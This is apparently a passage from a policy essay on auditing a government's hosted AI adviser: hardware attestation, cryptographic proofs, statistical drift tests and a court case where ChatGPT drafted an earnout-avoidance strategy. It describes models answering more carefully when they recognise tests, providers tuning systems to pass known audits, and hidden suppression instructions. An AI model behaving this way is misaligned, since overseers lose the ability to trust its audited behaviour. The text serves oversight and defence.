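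A cryptographic proof of inference lets anyone check which model produced an answer without needing a copy of the model. The provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, much as a digest does. With each answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that the answer follows from those weights and the question. One of Song's proofs took about 10 milliseconds to check on an ordinary processor.

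Producing a proof takes far longer. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) cites one system that needs just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, and another that needs about 25 seconds for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Song reports that the most efficient earlier system takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary service needs to read the prompt. Song's own system needed 450 seconds on a graphics processor for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. These figures come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which system is fastest, but they all show far more overhead than the few percent that attestation adds.

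Earlier systems also prove the result of a simplified model that calculates in whole numbers, and its answers can differ from those of the model actually in use. Song avoids this by checking random samples of the real computation, but at the default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in an answer and still have its proof accepted. In an 800-token assessment, the refinancing warning might take up 40 tokens, or 5 percent. Lowering the limit on such changes to 10 percent would require 6.6 times as many samples and still wouldn't guarantee that the check caught a missing warning. Song designed the system to catch providers who save money by doing less computation, and explicitly excludes small edits to the answer.

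Gong and colleagues add that a valid proof doesn't show that the provider did the computation a large model requires, although they exclude models with public weights from this finding.

| Check | What the verifier needs | Extra cost | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Expected digests and the chip makers' certificates | About 1 to 3 percent on well-configured B200s, plus start-up | Chip makers and whoever houses the machine |
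| Activation fingerprint | Weights, full text and random seed | At least one more pass through the model | The verifier's own copy of the model |
| Cryptographic proof | Commitment, question, answer and proof | Minutes per proof, except for very small models | The mathematics and the checking program |

For the finance minister's adviser, the sensible combination is attestation for every answer and a fingerprint check for every formal assessment. Cryptographic proofs would be most useful if the custodian had to use a closed model whose developer refused to run it on attested hardware. But they are still too slow for a large model, and they allow small edits, so they can't protect a single warning from being changed.

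### Who controls the building

Attestation is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. Imamura notes that researchers with such access have used cheap equipment to forge attestations from current chips. Chip makers treat these attacks as out of scope. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design assumes the company running the hardware may use its software to spy on or alter the protected machine, but will not physically attack the chip. AMD has begun to add protection against some physical attacks, but its design still does not promise to stop them.

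A principal who controls the building could therefore defeat the attestation. If the adviser runs in the finance ministry's basement, the minister's staff have the physical access that the chip's designers assumed nobody would misuse. They could forge a report that shows the approved model's digests while running a more agreeable model. The terminal, the cabinet secretary's check and the public log would all show a match.

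Imamura recommends housing the machines with a neutral party that has no reason to cheat, and considers large cloud companies natural candidates because they tightly control access to their data centres. For the minister's adviser, her ministry should also neither regulate the company nor pay it much. If she could send inspectors into the data centre on a pretext, renting space there would protect the adviser little better than keeping the machines in the basement.

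Proof of a machine's location helps because an ordinary attestation doesn't reveal where the chip is. A report from a chip that someone bought and took home can look as valid as one from a guarded data centre. On many recent processors, each chip signs with its own key, so the custodian's staff can record the chip's identity in a register when they install it in a known room. The terminal would then reject a valid report from any chip not on the register. To forge a report, an attacker would have to reach a registered machine, whereas without the register any chip of the right type might work.

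Response times can provide weaker evidence of where the machine is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a machine answers a challenge within half a millisecond, it can be at most 50 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. This could show that the adviser has not moved abroad, but not whether it is in a data centre or a ministry across the street. If someone has copied the chip's key, the response time shows only how far away the copy is. A register has a similar weakness, because it records only where the chip was when it was installed. The custodian would still need seals, cameras and unannounced visits to know that the chip has stayed there and that nobody has opened the machine.

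A military command that runs the adviser on its own classified machines can't use a neutral host. The custodian could post its own guards and seal the room, but soldiers may be able to overrule the guards. It would be safer to store each question, answer and random seed in a sealed log. After the operation, the office that holds the keys could rerun the questions with the same seeds on its own copy of the model, in a building the command doesn't control, and compare the answers. This would reveal a substitution too late to affect the operation, but in time for an inquiry. It works only if the command can't alter the log, so a second copy should go to the office whenever the network allows.

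Attestation can also fail without anyone entering the building. Asad and colleagues report that firmware flaws let researchers forge reports from the first generation of AMD chips with this design. When a chip maker learns of such a flaw, it withdraws trust from the affected version, and statements signed under that version no longer pass the check. Imamura proposes updating the machine and repeating the computation. If this happened in budget week, the minister might argue that the warning was no longer valid. The custodian should therefore mark the assessment as awaiting renewal, leave it in the cabinet's papers and run the sealed configuration again after the update.

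The cloud company can always switch the machine off. The hardware is not designed to prevent that, so the custodian needs a second site run by a different company.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature doesn't show that the advice is good, because a poor model can pass the check too. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", and note that a chip will correctly report the digest of software that contains a hidden back door. Jin and colleagues tested a content-safety guardrail that caught only 54 percent of unsafe content, although the attestation correctly showed that it had run. They warn developers not to advertise such an attestation as proof of safety.

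Attestation also does not show that the model is candid. If training had made it lenient towards one government, the leniency would be in the weights, and their digest would still match the manifest every day. Detecting the leniency requires statistical tests of how the adviser behaves. The adviser may also give a candid answer to a misleading question. The digest q lets an inquiry later confirm that the minister left out the date on which the loans fall due, but the signature on the answer is valid whether or not she included it.

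The minister may also not have read the assessment. Her terminal can record that the assessment was on screen for eleven minutes, but not whether she was looking at it. Her reply in the objection record is better evidence, particularly if it addresses the refinancing risk in terms an aide would not have written for her.

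## Testing whether the advice has drifted from a reference model

Attestation can prove that the finance minister's adviser runs the approved weights and instructions, but the adviser may still warn her less often than it did in spring because its library and memory keep changing. Training may also have made the adviser too lenient before anyone approved its weights. A divergence audit checks for both faults by comparing the adviser's answers with those of a reference model.

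The auditors should check separately whether the adviser is the same system as the reference model and whether it gives the same advice. Moving the adviser to another type of processor can change the wording of thousands of answers without removing any warnings. If a single misleading document enters the library, the adviser may stop giving the refinancing warning even though almost all its other answers stay the same.

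*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) similarly separates whether a safety claim is true from which system it concerns. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably more agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model kept its name throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied. OpenAI attaches an identifier to its answers, but when Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 observations of it, covering six model names over two months, they found that none of the six could be reliably traced to one configuration.

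### Is it the same system?

A language model's answers vary by chance, so two different answers to one question prove nothing. The auditors have to compare the whole range of answers that each system gives. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

P is the distribution of the reference model's answers to a question, and x and x′ are two answers drawn from it. Q is the adviser's distribution, and y and y′ are drawn from that. k scores how similar two answers are, and E is the average over many draws. If the systems are the same, answers from different systems are on average as similar as answers from the same system, and the distance is zero.

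Suppose the question allows only "yes" or "no", and k is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. The reference model outputs "yes" 80 percent of the time and the adviser 50 percent. Two reference answers match with probability 0.68, two adviser answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches an adviser answer with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same token. To test whether a distance is larger than chance would produce, the auditors can pool all the answers, split them randomly into two groups, and recompute the distance, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original, they conclude that the systems differ. This 5 percent threshold is the significance level, the rate of false alarms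 they accept.

Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each. Their test detected compressed or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4 percent. It also detected further training more than half the time after only 42 steps, even when the training was on programming and the test used other text. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Some of these differed from Meta's release as much as a different developer's model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

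*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per question from the adviser. The auditors draw 100 answers to the same question from their own copy of the reference model. They then score these and the adviser's answer by how improbable the wording is under the reference model. If the adviser's answer scores higher than 97 of the 100, its rank is 0.97. Over 100 questions, the ranks of an unchanged adviser should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, the adviser often uses wording that the reference model would rarely produce.

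Zhu and colleagues scored each test by its average detection rate as the share of altered answers rose from none to all. Their test scored 0.86 to 0.90 at detecting hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules, 0.39 to 0.64 at detecting compression to 4 bits per weight, and no more than 0.13 at detecting compression to 8 bits. The scores for hidden prompts are encouraging, but those prompts changed the model's overall manner, while a line telling the adviser to treat the financing as settled would affect far fewer answers.

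Border-input tracking, or B3IT, detects changes to a model by asking questions that have two almost equally likely first words. Chauvin and colleagues found such near-ties on most commercial services. At the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes answers with one word and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the words stops appearing. With five such questions and three answers to each, B3IT could rank a changed model above an unchanged one about 90 percent of the time. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. For the same cost, the best rival method that sees only text managed 61 percent. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 commercial services, B3IT found lasting changes at eight. One company's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

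*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that asks a model the same questions every few hours and compares each round of answers with a baseline. In tests with hourly rounds, it detected changes to the model, its version, its compression or the software running it at the next round. It took 18 rounds to detect a small cut in the randomness setting, from 0.7 to 0.6. The monitor also flagged a change at one provider in December 2025 that turned out to be a switch of hardware after a machine failed.

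### What identity tests miss

These tests work best when someone has altered most of the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the text of compressed models from that of the originals, but the classifiers did no better than chance. The maximum mean discrepancy test did better on large models, but when only 20 percent of the answers came from the compressed version, its detection rate fell to about 5 percent, the same as its false-alarm rate. On smaller models, its detection rate stayed below 20 percent even when every answer was altered, much worse than Gao and colleagues reported.

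Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to each token reveal more than its text. Commercial services often withhold these probabilities, but the custodian can give them to the auditors. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the tests by Gao and Zhu compare ranges of answers, not individual answers produced with a shared random seed. To verify a particular assessment, the audit office therefore needs the activation fingerprint, which uses the recorded seed.

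Researchers designed most identity tests to catch companies that substitute a cheaper model, so they treat an alarm caused by a new system prompt as a mistake, but the minister's auditors would want that alarm. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models three different system prompts each, without changing the weights. The test by Gao and colleagues flagged 10 of the 15 combinations, and the one by Zhu and colleagues flagged eight. In three of the five models, adding a single blank space as a system prompt set off the test by Gao and colleagues.

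Wang and colleagues' own test checks which of several equivalent tools a model picks, such as which of three calendar programs, and it flagged only one of the 15. Auditors could use the tests together to help locate a change. If the adviser's wording has shifted but its choice of tools hasn't, someone has more likely edited the system prompt than replaced the weights. But all five models had fewer than two billion parameters, so the auditors should try this on the adviser itself before relying on it.

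*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for even simpler choices, such as a number from a list, and each audit costs at most five cents. It cautions that an auditor can't tell from a difference in these answers alone whether the cause is another model, a document search or some other part of the service.

| Test | Requests to the adviser per check | What the auditors also need | Main weakness |
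|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | About 250 | As many answers from the reference | Misses a change to a small share of answers |
| Rank-based uniformity | 100 | 100 reference answers per question, with token probabilities | Misses light compression |
| Border inputs | 15 | 50 earlier answers to each of five questions | May need new questions after each change |
| Repeated fingerprint | 800 short ones | An earlier fingerprint | Slow to notice small changes in randomness |
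| Tool choice | 1,000 | The same choices from the reference | Mostly ignores the system prompt |
| Simple choices | 250 | A stored set of reference choices | Cannot show the cause |

Border inputs take little enough compute that the auditors could run them on the minister's adviser every hour. The manifest would have to let the auditors set the randomness to its minimum for these inputs. They could also run a test with longer answers each month and after every approved change.

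### Does it give the same counsel?

The auditors also need to compare the hosted adviser's objection rate with the reference model's, because none of these tests checks whether an answer contains a warning.

The auditors write the plans in pairs. In one plan, a government pays for a subsidy with loans that fall due within a year and has no reserve to repay them. The other plan is the same except that the loans run for ten years at a fixed rate. This sound plan is the control. Without it, an adviser that attached a refinancing warning to every plan would get a perfect score, even though the minister would soon stop reading its warnings.

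Past audit reports are a good source of flawed plans, because someone has already established what went wrong. The auditors should change the names and figures so that the model can't recall the case from its training. They should also leave out plans whose flaw is so obvious that the adviser would mention it under almost any instructions.

An assistant then removes names, version numbers and distinctive layout from the answers and shuffles them, so that graders don't know which system wrote each one. For both twins, the graders judge whether the answer warns that the state may be unable to renew the loans and gives this as a reason to reconsider. A passing mention in the last paragraph doesn't count. Two people grade each answer, and a third decides when they disagree. An AI grader would be cheaper, but it might overlook the same things as the adviser, so people should still grade a random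 sample.

The auditors should grade each of the adviser's five draws as well as the finished assessment. The assessment includes any objection that appears in at least two draws, so it can hide drift. If the share of single draws containing a warning falls from 90 to 60 percent, the warning still appears in 91 percent of assessments.

Before they see any answers, the auditors need to write down the number of plans, the grading rule and the size of the fall that will count as an alarm, lodge the document with the audit office and publish its digest. Otherwise they could keep adding plans until a difference appeared, or stop as soon as one disappeared. A sensible rule for the minister's adviser might require a statistically significant fall of at least ten points in warnings about flawed plans. A rise of ten points in warnings about sound plans should also count as an alarm, since it might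 mean the custodian is pushing its own views.

The minimum size matters because with enough answers even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. A trivial rewording of the question raised the share of "yes" answers from 87 to 95 percent. They propose sampling answers to several harmless rewordings first, then reporting a difference only if the new answers fall outside the range those rewordings produce. The auditors could likewise write each plan in three or four equivalent ways and measure how much the objection rate varies.

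### Which reference to use

The simplest reference is the same model without the custodian's system prompt, filter or memory. Comparing the two shows how these additions change the advice. Since the prompt includes an instruction to object, the hosted adviser ought to warn at least as often as the bare model. If it warns less, something in the configuration is suppressing objections. Both should receive the same documents, or the bare model may miss flaws because it lacks the debt office's figures. The comparison can't reveal leniency in the weights, because both systems use the same weights.

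Comparing the adviser with its last approved configuration shows what has changed since approval. An identity test is also useful here, because the two should match in everything except the library and memory. But the comparison won't reveal faults that were already present at approval, and it may never detect a series of small losses. If each of ten approved changes lowers the objection rate by two points, the rate falls from 80 to 60 percent, yet the auditors would need about 6,500 plans per system to detect each drop reliably. They should therefore also keep the first approved configuration and test the adviser against it every year.

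Comparing the adviser with another developer's model can reveal leniency that the adviser's developer trained into the weights. An identity test would be pointless because the two are known to be different models, and if one objects more often, it may only be because it is better at budgets. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family usually write more alike than models of the same size from different families, so a smaller version of the adviser's own model would add little.

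Models from different developers can still share a fault, perhaps because they learned from many of the same texts. Forethought's informal comparison gives a possible example, since all three chatbots too rarely asked whether the person had framed the question well. If the adviser and the reference both fail to ask why the loans are so short, the audit will find no divergence. The planted flaws help because people, not models, decided what the right answer was. The auditors should require the adviser to object to a minimum share of these flaws, perhaps 70 percent, however the reference performs. This doesn't help with flaws that the human experts also overlooked.

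| Reference | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, without the custodian's additions | Suppression by the system prompt, filter or memory | Leniency in the weights |
| Last approved configuration | Changes since approval | Faults present at approval; slow decline over many changes |
| First approved configuration | Slow decline | Faults present from the start |
| Another developer's model | Leniency peculiar to one developer | Faults that both models share |
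| Flaws planted by experts | Faults that all the models share | Flaws the experts missed |

### How many plans the auditors need

Suppose the reference model objects to 80 percent of flawed plans and the auditors want to detect a fall to 60 percent. They accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of catching a real fall of that size, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The number of flawed plans they need for each system is:

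n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.960 comes from the 5 percent significance level, counting both rises and falls, and the 0.842 comes from the 80 percent power. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.6, the formula gives about 79 plans for each model. If the reference objected to 63 of its 79 plans and the adviser to 47, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. If the adviser instead objected to 53, the difference would not be significant.

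A careful principal, or someone acting for her, might alter only a quarter of the requests. The adviser would then object to 60 percent of the flawed plans in that quarter and 80 percent of the rest, or 75 percent overall. To detect the drop from 80 to 75 percent, the auditors need about 1,091 plans per system instead of 79. If an expert takes two hours to write each plan, that means more than a year of work instead of about a month.

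The auditors can reduce the number of plans they need by separately testing the subjects on which someone is most likely to interfere. If the altered quarter consists of the questions on borrowing, the fall on those questions is still the full 20 points. The auditors might choose four subjects in advance and test each at a significance level of 1.25 percent, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5 percent. That takes 112 plans per subject, or 448 in all. Testing by subject doesn't help if the alterations are spread at random across all subjects.

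Giving both systems the same plans also helps, because the auditors can then compare only the plans on which the two disagree. Suppose the reference raises a flaw that the adviser misses in 22 percent of plans, and the reverse happens in 2 percent. The adviser still raises flaws 20 points less often, but about 45 plans are enough to detect the drop. How many fewer plans the auditors need depends on how often the systems agree, which they won't know until they run a first round. They can't make up for having too few plans by asking about the same one many times, since that shows only how the adviser treats that one flaw.

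Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If the auditors test every week at the 5 percent level and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93 percent, and they would soon learn to ignore alarms. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent by 52 and test each week at about 0.1 percent, which lowers the yearly chance to just under 5 percent. Each weekly test then needs more plans to detect the same drift.

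| Fall in the objection rate | Plans per system, single test | Plans per system, each of 52 weekly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 60 percent | 79 | 172 |
| 80 to 75 percent | 1,091 | About 2,390 |
| 80 to 78 percent | 6,507 | About 14,200 |

Few audit offices could write 172 new plans a week. They could instead accumulate evidence from small weekly batches, as Leshin and colleagues do for their fingerprints with a method based on e-values. In a simple version, the auditors set a tally to 1 at the start of each quarter. For every flawed plan, they multiply the tally by 0.75 if the adviser objects and by 2 if it doesn't. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 60 percent objection rate divided by its probability at an 80 percent rate (60/80 and 40/20).

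As long as the true rate is 80 percent, the average factor is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, so the tally does not grow on average. The chance that it reaches 80 at any point in a quarter is then at most 1 in 80, so the chance of a false alarm over four quarters is at most 5 percent. If the rate drops to 60 percent at the start of a quarter, the tally takes a little over 40 plans on average to reach 80, or between four and five weeks at ten plans a week.

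This tally is designed to detect large falls and would usually miss a fall to 75 percent. It also assumes the 80 percent figure is right. If the auditors wrote harder plans in June than in March, the tally would rise even if the adviser had not changed, so they should shuffle the plans before dividing them into batches.

### Questions that look like the minister's own

An adviser's answers to artificial questions may reveal little about how it handles the minister's real requests, which come with untidy attachments, half-finished spreadsheets and instructions about length. If the auditors send a tidy paragraph with one obvious flaw, they test only whether the adviser can spot flaws in that kind of text. They should instead base their questions on her past requests, changing the sensitive figures but keeping the length, format and tone. Cleared auditors can write these questions inside the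 secure system, so that the originals never leave it.

Test plans that resemble real ones are also harder for the model to recognise as tests. A model that recognises a test may answer more carefully than usual, which can hide a real decline. Suppose both systems recognise 40 percent of the test plans and object to 95 percent of the flawed plans they recognise. On the rest, the reference objects to 80 percent and the hosted adviser to 60 percent. The measured rates are then 86 and 74 percent, so a 20-point fall on unrecognised plans appears as a 12-point fall overall. Detecting it takes about 171 plans, more than twice as many as if neither system recognised any of the tests.

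The problem is worse if someone has deliberately made the suppression depend on whether a question is real. A hidden instruction could apply only to files with the ministry's letterhead, and tests without the letterhead would then show no suppression. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that tunes a changed system to give its old answers to the questions an auditor is likely to ask. The test questions therefore have to reach the adviser through the same encrypted channel as the minister's, in the same format, at varying times of day. They also have to run in a session that adds nothing to the real objection record.

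To check whether the test requests pass as real ones, the auditors can mix the two and ask a separate model and a few officials to tell them apart. If they are right about half the time, the disguise is probably good. If they are right 80 percent of the time, the auditors should find out how they could tell. The adviser might still notice something that they missed.

The questions have to be secret, and the auditors should use each one only once, because a system can imitate another well enough to pass a known test and still behave differently on other questions. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's choices on 48 test questions. Their test detected no difference between the two models on those questions, but it did detect one on 12 questions that the small model had not seen. The experiment involved choices between tools, so it is only indirect evidence about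 warnings.

Secrecy also lets the auditors cheat. They could write unfair plans to discredit the adviser or easy ones to protect the custodian. Before each round, they should publish a digest of the plans, the twins and the grading rule, prepared the same way as the secret annex's. An inspector with clearance reads a random tenth of the plans before the round and checks that the flaws are serious and that the sound plans are sound. After the round, the auditors publish the plans with the answers and grades, so anyone can recompute the digest and regrade the answers. If a plan contains state secrets, only cleared inspectors can make these checks.

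The minister's office may comment on the published plans. If it shows that a supposedly serious flaw in a plan was trivial, the auditors should drop that plan from both systems' scores and recalculate them.

### Legitimate difference or suppressed warning

The objection rate can fall for harmless reasons. The debt office may have published new figures, or the filter may have removed a restricted number along with the sentence around it. Identity tests can raise alarms over even more trivial things. In one of Zhu and colleagues' trials, the maximum mean discrepancy test flagged a commercial service every time because its answers lacked a leading space. Restoring the space reduced the flagging rate to 21 percent.

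To find the cause, the auditors can rerun the plans on a sealed copy of the adviser, changing one part at a time. Suppose the adviser missed 30 flaws that the reference caught. When rerun unchanged, the copy catches five of them by chance. It catches six with the old system prompt, five with the old memory, and 26 with last month's library, so the cause is almost certainly in the library. The auditors need the unchanged run for comparison because they picked plans on which the adviser had done badly, and it would catch a few of the flaws on a second try anyway.

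They then have to read what someone added to the library. If it is a signed agreement in which the lenders extend their loans to ten years, the adviser is right to drop the warning for plans that rely on those loans. If it is a ministry memo that calls renewal "certain" without evidence, the adviser should have attributed the claim to the ministry and kept the warning. No statistical test can distinguish these cases. It also helps to check whether the adviser explains why it dropped the warning and cites the new document, as an honest adviser normally would.

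The auditors should also look at who benefits from the change. They can submit identical plans, some under the minister's name and some under the opposition's. A change caused by new economic data should affect both equally. If the adviser objects to 80 percent of the flawed plans submitted as the opposition's but only 60 percent of those submitted as the minister's, it is favouring her, whether because of an instruction, a stored note or its training.

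Even a logged and approved change can suppress warnings, so approval does not guarantee candid advice. An unlogged change breaches the rules even if the advice remains as candid as before.

### What the auditors do after an alarm

The two kinds of test together suggest where to look first.

| Identity test | Objection rate | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | No fall | No large change, though small changes and shared faults remain possible |
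| Difference | No fall | New hardware, software or formatting; possibly an edit on a subject outside the test |
| No difference | Fall | New documents or memory, or an edit limited to certain subjects |
| Difference | Fall | An edited system prompt, retrained weights or another model |

An alarm is a reason to investigate, but Wang and colleagues state that a rejection by their test does not prove misconduct by the provider. The periods below are examples.

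1. Within an hour, the auditors copy the logs, the manifest and the current memory to a sealed store, before anyone can tidy them up.
2. On the same day they look for their own mistakes. They check the formatting, have new graders read a sample of the answers and confirm that the reference is still running in its known configuration.
3. Within three days they repeat the test with new plans from a secret reserve, and they double the number. With 158 plans per system, they would detect a real fall from 80 to 60 percent about 98 percent of the time. If nothing has changed, the chance that two separate tests both give a false alarm is 0.25 percent.
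4. Meanwhile they compare the attested digests with the manifest and rerun recent assessments with the recorded seeds. If the digests match and the reruns don't, they should suspect the hardware and inspect the building.
5. If the repeat confirms the fall, they change one part at a time until they find the cause. They report it to the custodian, the key-holders and the minister, and publish everything except the secret material.

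The auditors can't repair the adviser, because they would then be auditing their own work. The custodian repairs it under its emergency powers or on the key-holders' orders. If the fault was already in the last approved version, the custodian has to restore an earlier one. If the fault is in the weights, the custodian has to suspend the adviser until the key-holders approve another model.

The custodian also reruns the assessments the adviser has produced since its last clean test, using a configuration that passed, and sends both versions to whoever received the original. If the alarm comes in budget week, the cabinet should receive the existing assessment marked as under review, followed by the rerun, which takes minutes. Because the alarm was about missing warnings, it gives the cabinet no reason to disregard a refinancing warning that did appear, though the minister may argue that an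 adviser under investigation should be ignored.

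## How a principal gets a different answer from another system

The locks, signatures and audits protect only the hosted adviser. If the finance minister dislikes its warning about short-term loans, she can open a public chatbot on her phone and describe the budget to it instead. In the best-documented case of a leader doing something similar, the chief executive of Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, turned to ChatGPT in June 2025 after a colleague warned him against his plan.

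### Krafton and the 250 million dollar earnout

The Delaware Court of Chancery set out the facts after a trial, in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (Will, 2026). In 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater game *Subnautica*, for $500 million and promised the sellers an earnout, a further payment of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's revenue. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, so it would owe the full $250 million if revenue reached about $150 million. The contract left the studio's head, Ted Gill, and its founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, in control of operations, including launch dates. Krafton could dismiss them only for cause, such as fraud or intentional dishonesty.

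The studio planned to release an early version of *Subnautica 2* in August 2025. Krafton's finance team forecast that a successful release would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million in its base case and $242.2 million in its best case. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the purchase of the studio and thought the company had overpaid. He feared that paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover".

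Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him more than once. Around the end of May, she told him the game was not in such bad shape, which could make its quality debatable if the dispute went to court. On 2 June, she wrote that Krafton would probably owe the earnout even if it dismissed the three for cause, and that a dismissal could bring a lawsuit and harm the company's reputation.

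Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He complained to Park that Krafton had a contract under which it could "only be dragged around". Kim deleted the chat, so his message to Park is the main evidence of what ChatGPT answered. In the English translation, he wrote that ChatGPT "starts to answer" this way, so its earlier answers may have been more encouraging.

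At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked what Krafton should do if the negotiations failed. ChatGPT produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", whose summary had five parts:

1. Tell the public repeatedly that the dispute is about quality and the trust of fans.
2. Take control of the publishing rights and of access to the game's code.
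3. Prepare a legal defence, log all communications and seek outside advice.
4. Pay key staff to stay, and line up replacements in case they leave.
5. Combine pressure with incentives, so that moderates in the studio push for a compromise.

The court found that Krafton followed most of this over the next month. On 12 June it posted a message on the studio's own websites saying that it had asked the founders to lead the game again and, falsely, that they were considering it. Krafton locked the studio out of its publishing account on Steam, the online store where it sold most of its PC games. The legal department wrote memos and sent the founders a letter of demands. When talks about a buyout stalled, the head of strategy, Richard Yoon, suggested to Kim that it might be easier "to just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton dismissed all three. The only reason it gave was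 that they intended to release the game too early.

The sellers' representative sued nine days later. Krafton then dropped its original reason and argued that the founders had hidden their withdrawal from game development, and that all three had downloaded large amounts of company data. On 16 March 2026 Vice Chancellor Lori Will rejected both arguments. She found that Krafton had known about the founders' smaller roles and accepted them. She called the downloads wrong, but found that the three had made them to protect the studio, without the intent to deceive that the contract required.

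Will reinstated Gill, gave him back control of the launch and ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam. She did not reinstate the founders, who had already left the daily work to him. She also extended the earnout period to 15 September 2026, adding the 258 days Gill had been absent, and the sellers could extend it by another six months. She left the question of whether Krafton owed them any money for a second phase of the case.

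Within days the sellers' lawyers accused Krafton of defying the order. Gill's replacement had told staff that the game was ready for release in May, a decision that now belonged to Gill. Krafton's lawyers answered that the message had only celebrated a decision made before the judgment, according to VGC's *Reinstated Subnautica 2 studio CEO says publisher Krafton ‘self-servingly’ chose its release*. No ruling on that complaint is publicly known. On 1 July 2026 Krafton disclosed that the two sides had settled the lawsuit but did not reveal the terms, as 문 reported in *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* (2026). The settlement appears to have come before the court decided whether Krafton owed damages. Gill left the studio again, as Holt reported in *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (2026).

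### The same chatbot, a different question

Park and ChatGPT gave Kim the same unwelcome answer about whether Krafton could escape the payment. He got help by asking instead what Krafton should do if the sellers refused a deal, which ChatGPT could answer without contradicting its first answer. Nothing in the judgment suggests that ChatGPT ever told him the plan was lawful. The finance minister could do the same by asking how to present her budget to the lenders instead of whether the state can afford it.

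The warnings in the judgment came from Park, a senior colleague who ran corporate development. Kim set aside her warning of a lawsuit, which came five weeks later. He did not simply bypass his lawyers, since the legal department had joined the discussions by the end of May and later helped carry out the plan. The judgment does not record what the department advised him.

It is also unclear how much difference ChatGPT made. Kim was already considering dismissals before the exchange of 2 June, and a determined executive could have got a similar plan from consultants. Using the chatbot meant he didn't have to ask someone who might have repeated Park's warning. The title of a memorandum from the law firm Mayer Brown, *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger), gives the chats more weight than the judgment does. Krafton lost because it had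 no valid cause for the dismissals. The chats helped show its motive, but so did Kim's messages to his colleagues.

A hosted adviser with the locked instructions proposed earlier should have given Kim his takeover plan with the warning still attached. But he could have got the plan without the warning from ChatGPT a minute later.

### Heads of government and public chatbots

Political leaders use the same services. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and its French rival Le Chat, if only for a second opinion. He said he asked, for example, what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes "didn't vote for ChatGPT". Kristersson's spokesman replied that the prime minister did not enter sensitive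 information. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has also used public chatbots.

Using a chatbot is not evidence that either man wanted agreement. In his second example, Kristersson asks for disagreement. If his government had a hosted adviser, a ban on other systems would end a habit that could improve his decisions. But a leader who asks for criticism and one who keeps asking until the criticism stops may use the same app, and they look alike to outsiders.

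### Four routes to another answer

The simplest route is to open an account with a rival service, but this leaves records with the company and often on the user's own devices. The law firm Sidley warns in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* that an executive's exchanges with an AI tool may not be privileged (protected from disclosure in court) if they don't involve legal advice from counsel, in which case they can become evidence. Kim deleted his chat about cancelling the earnout, but his message to Park survived, as did the strategy he had shared with Yoon. Such records usually come to light only if somebody sues, which is too late for a cabinet voting on the budget this week.

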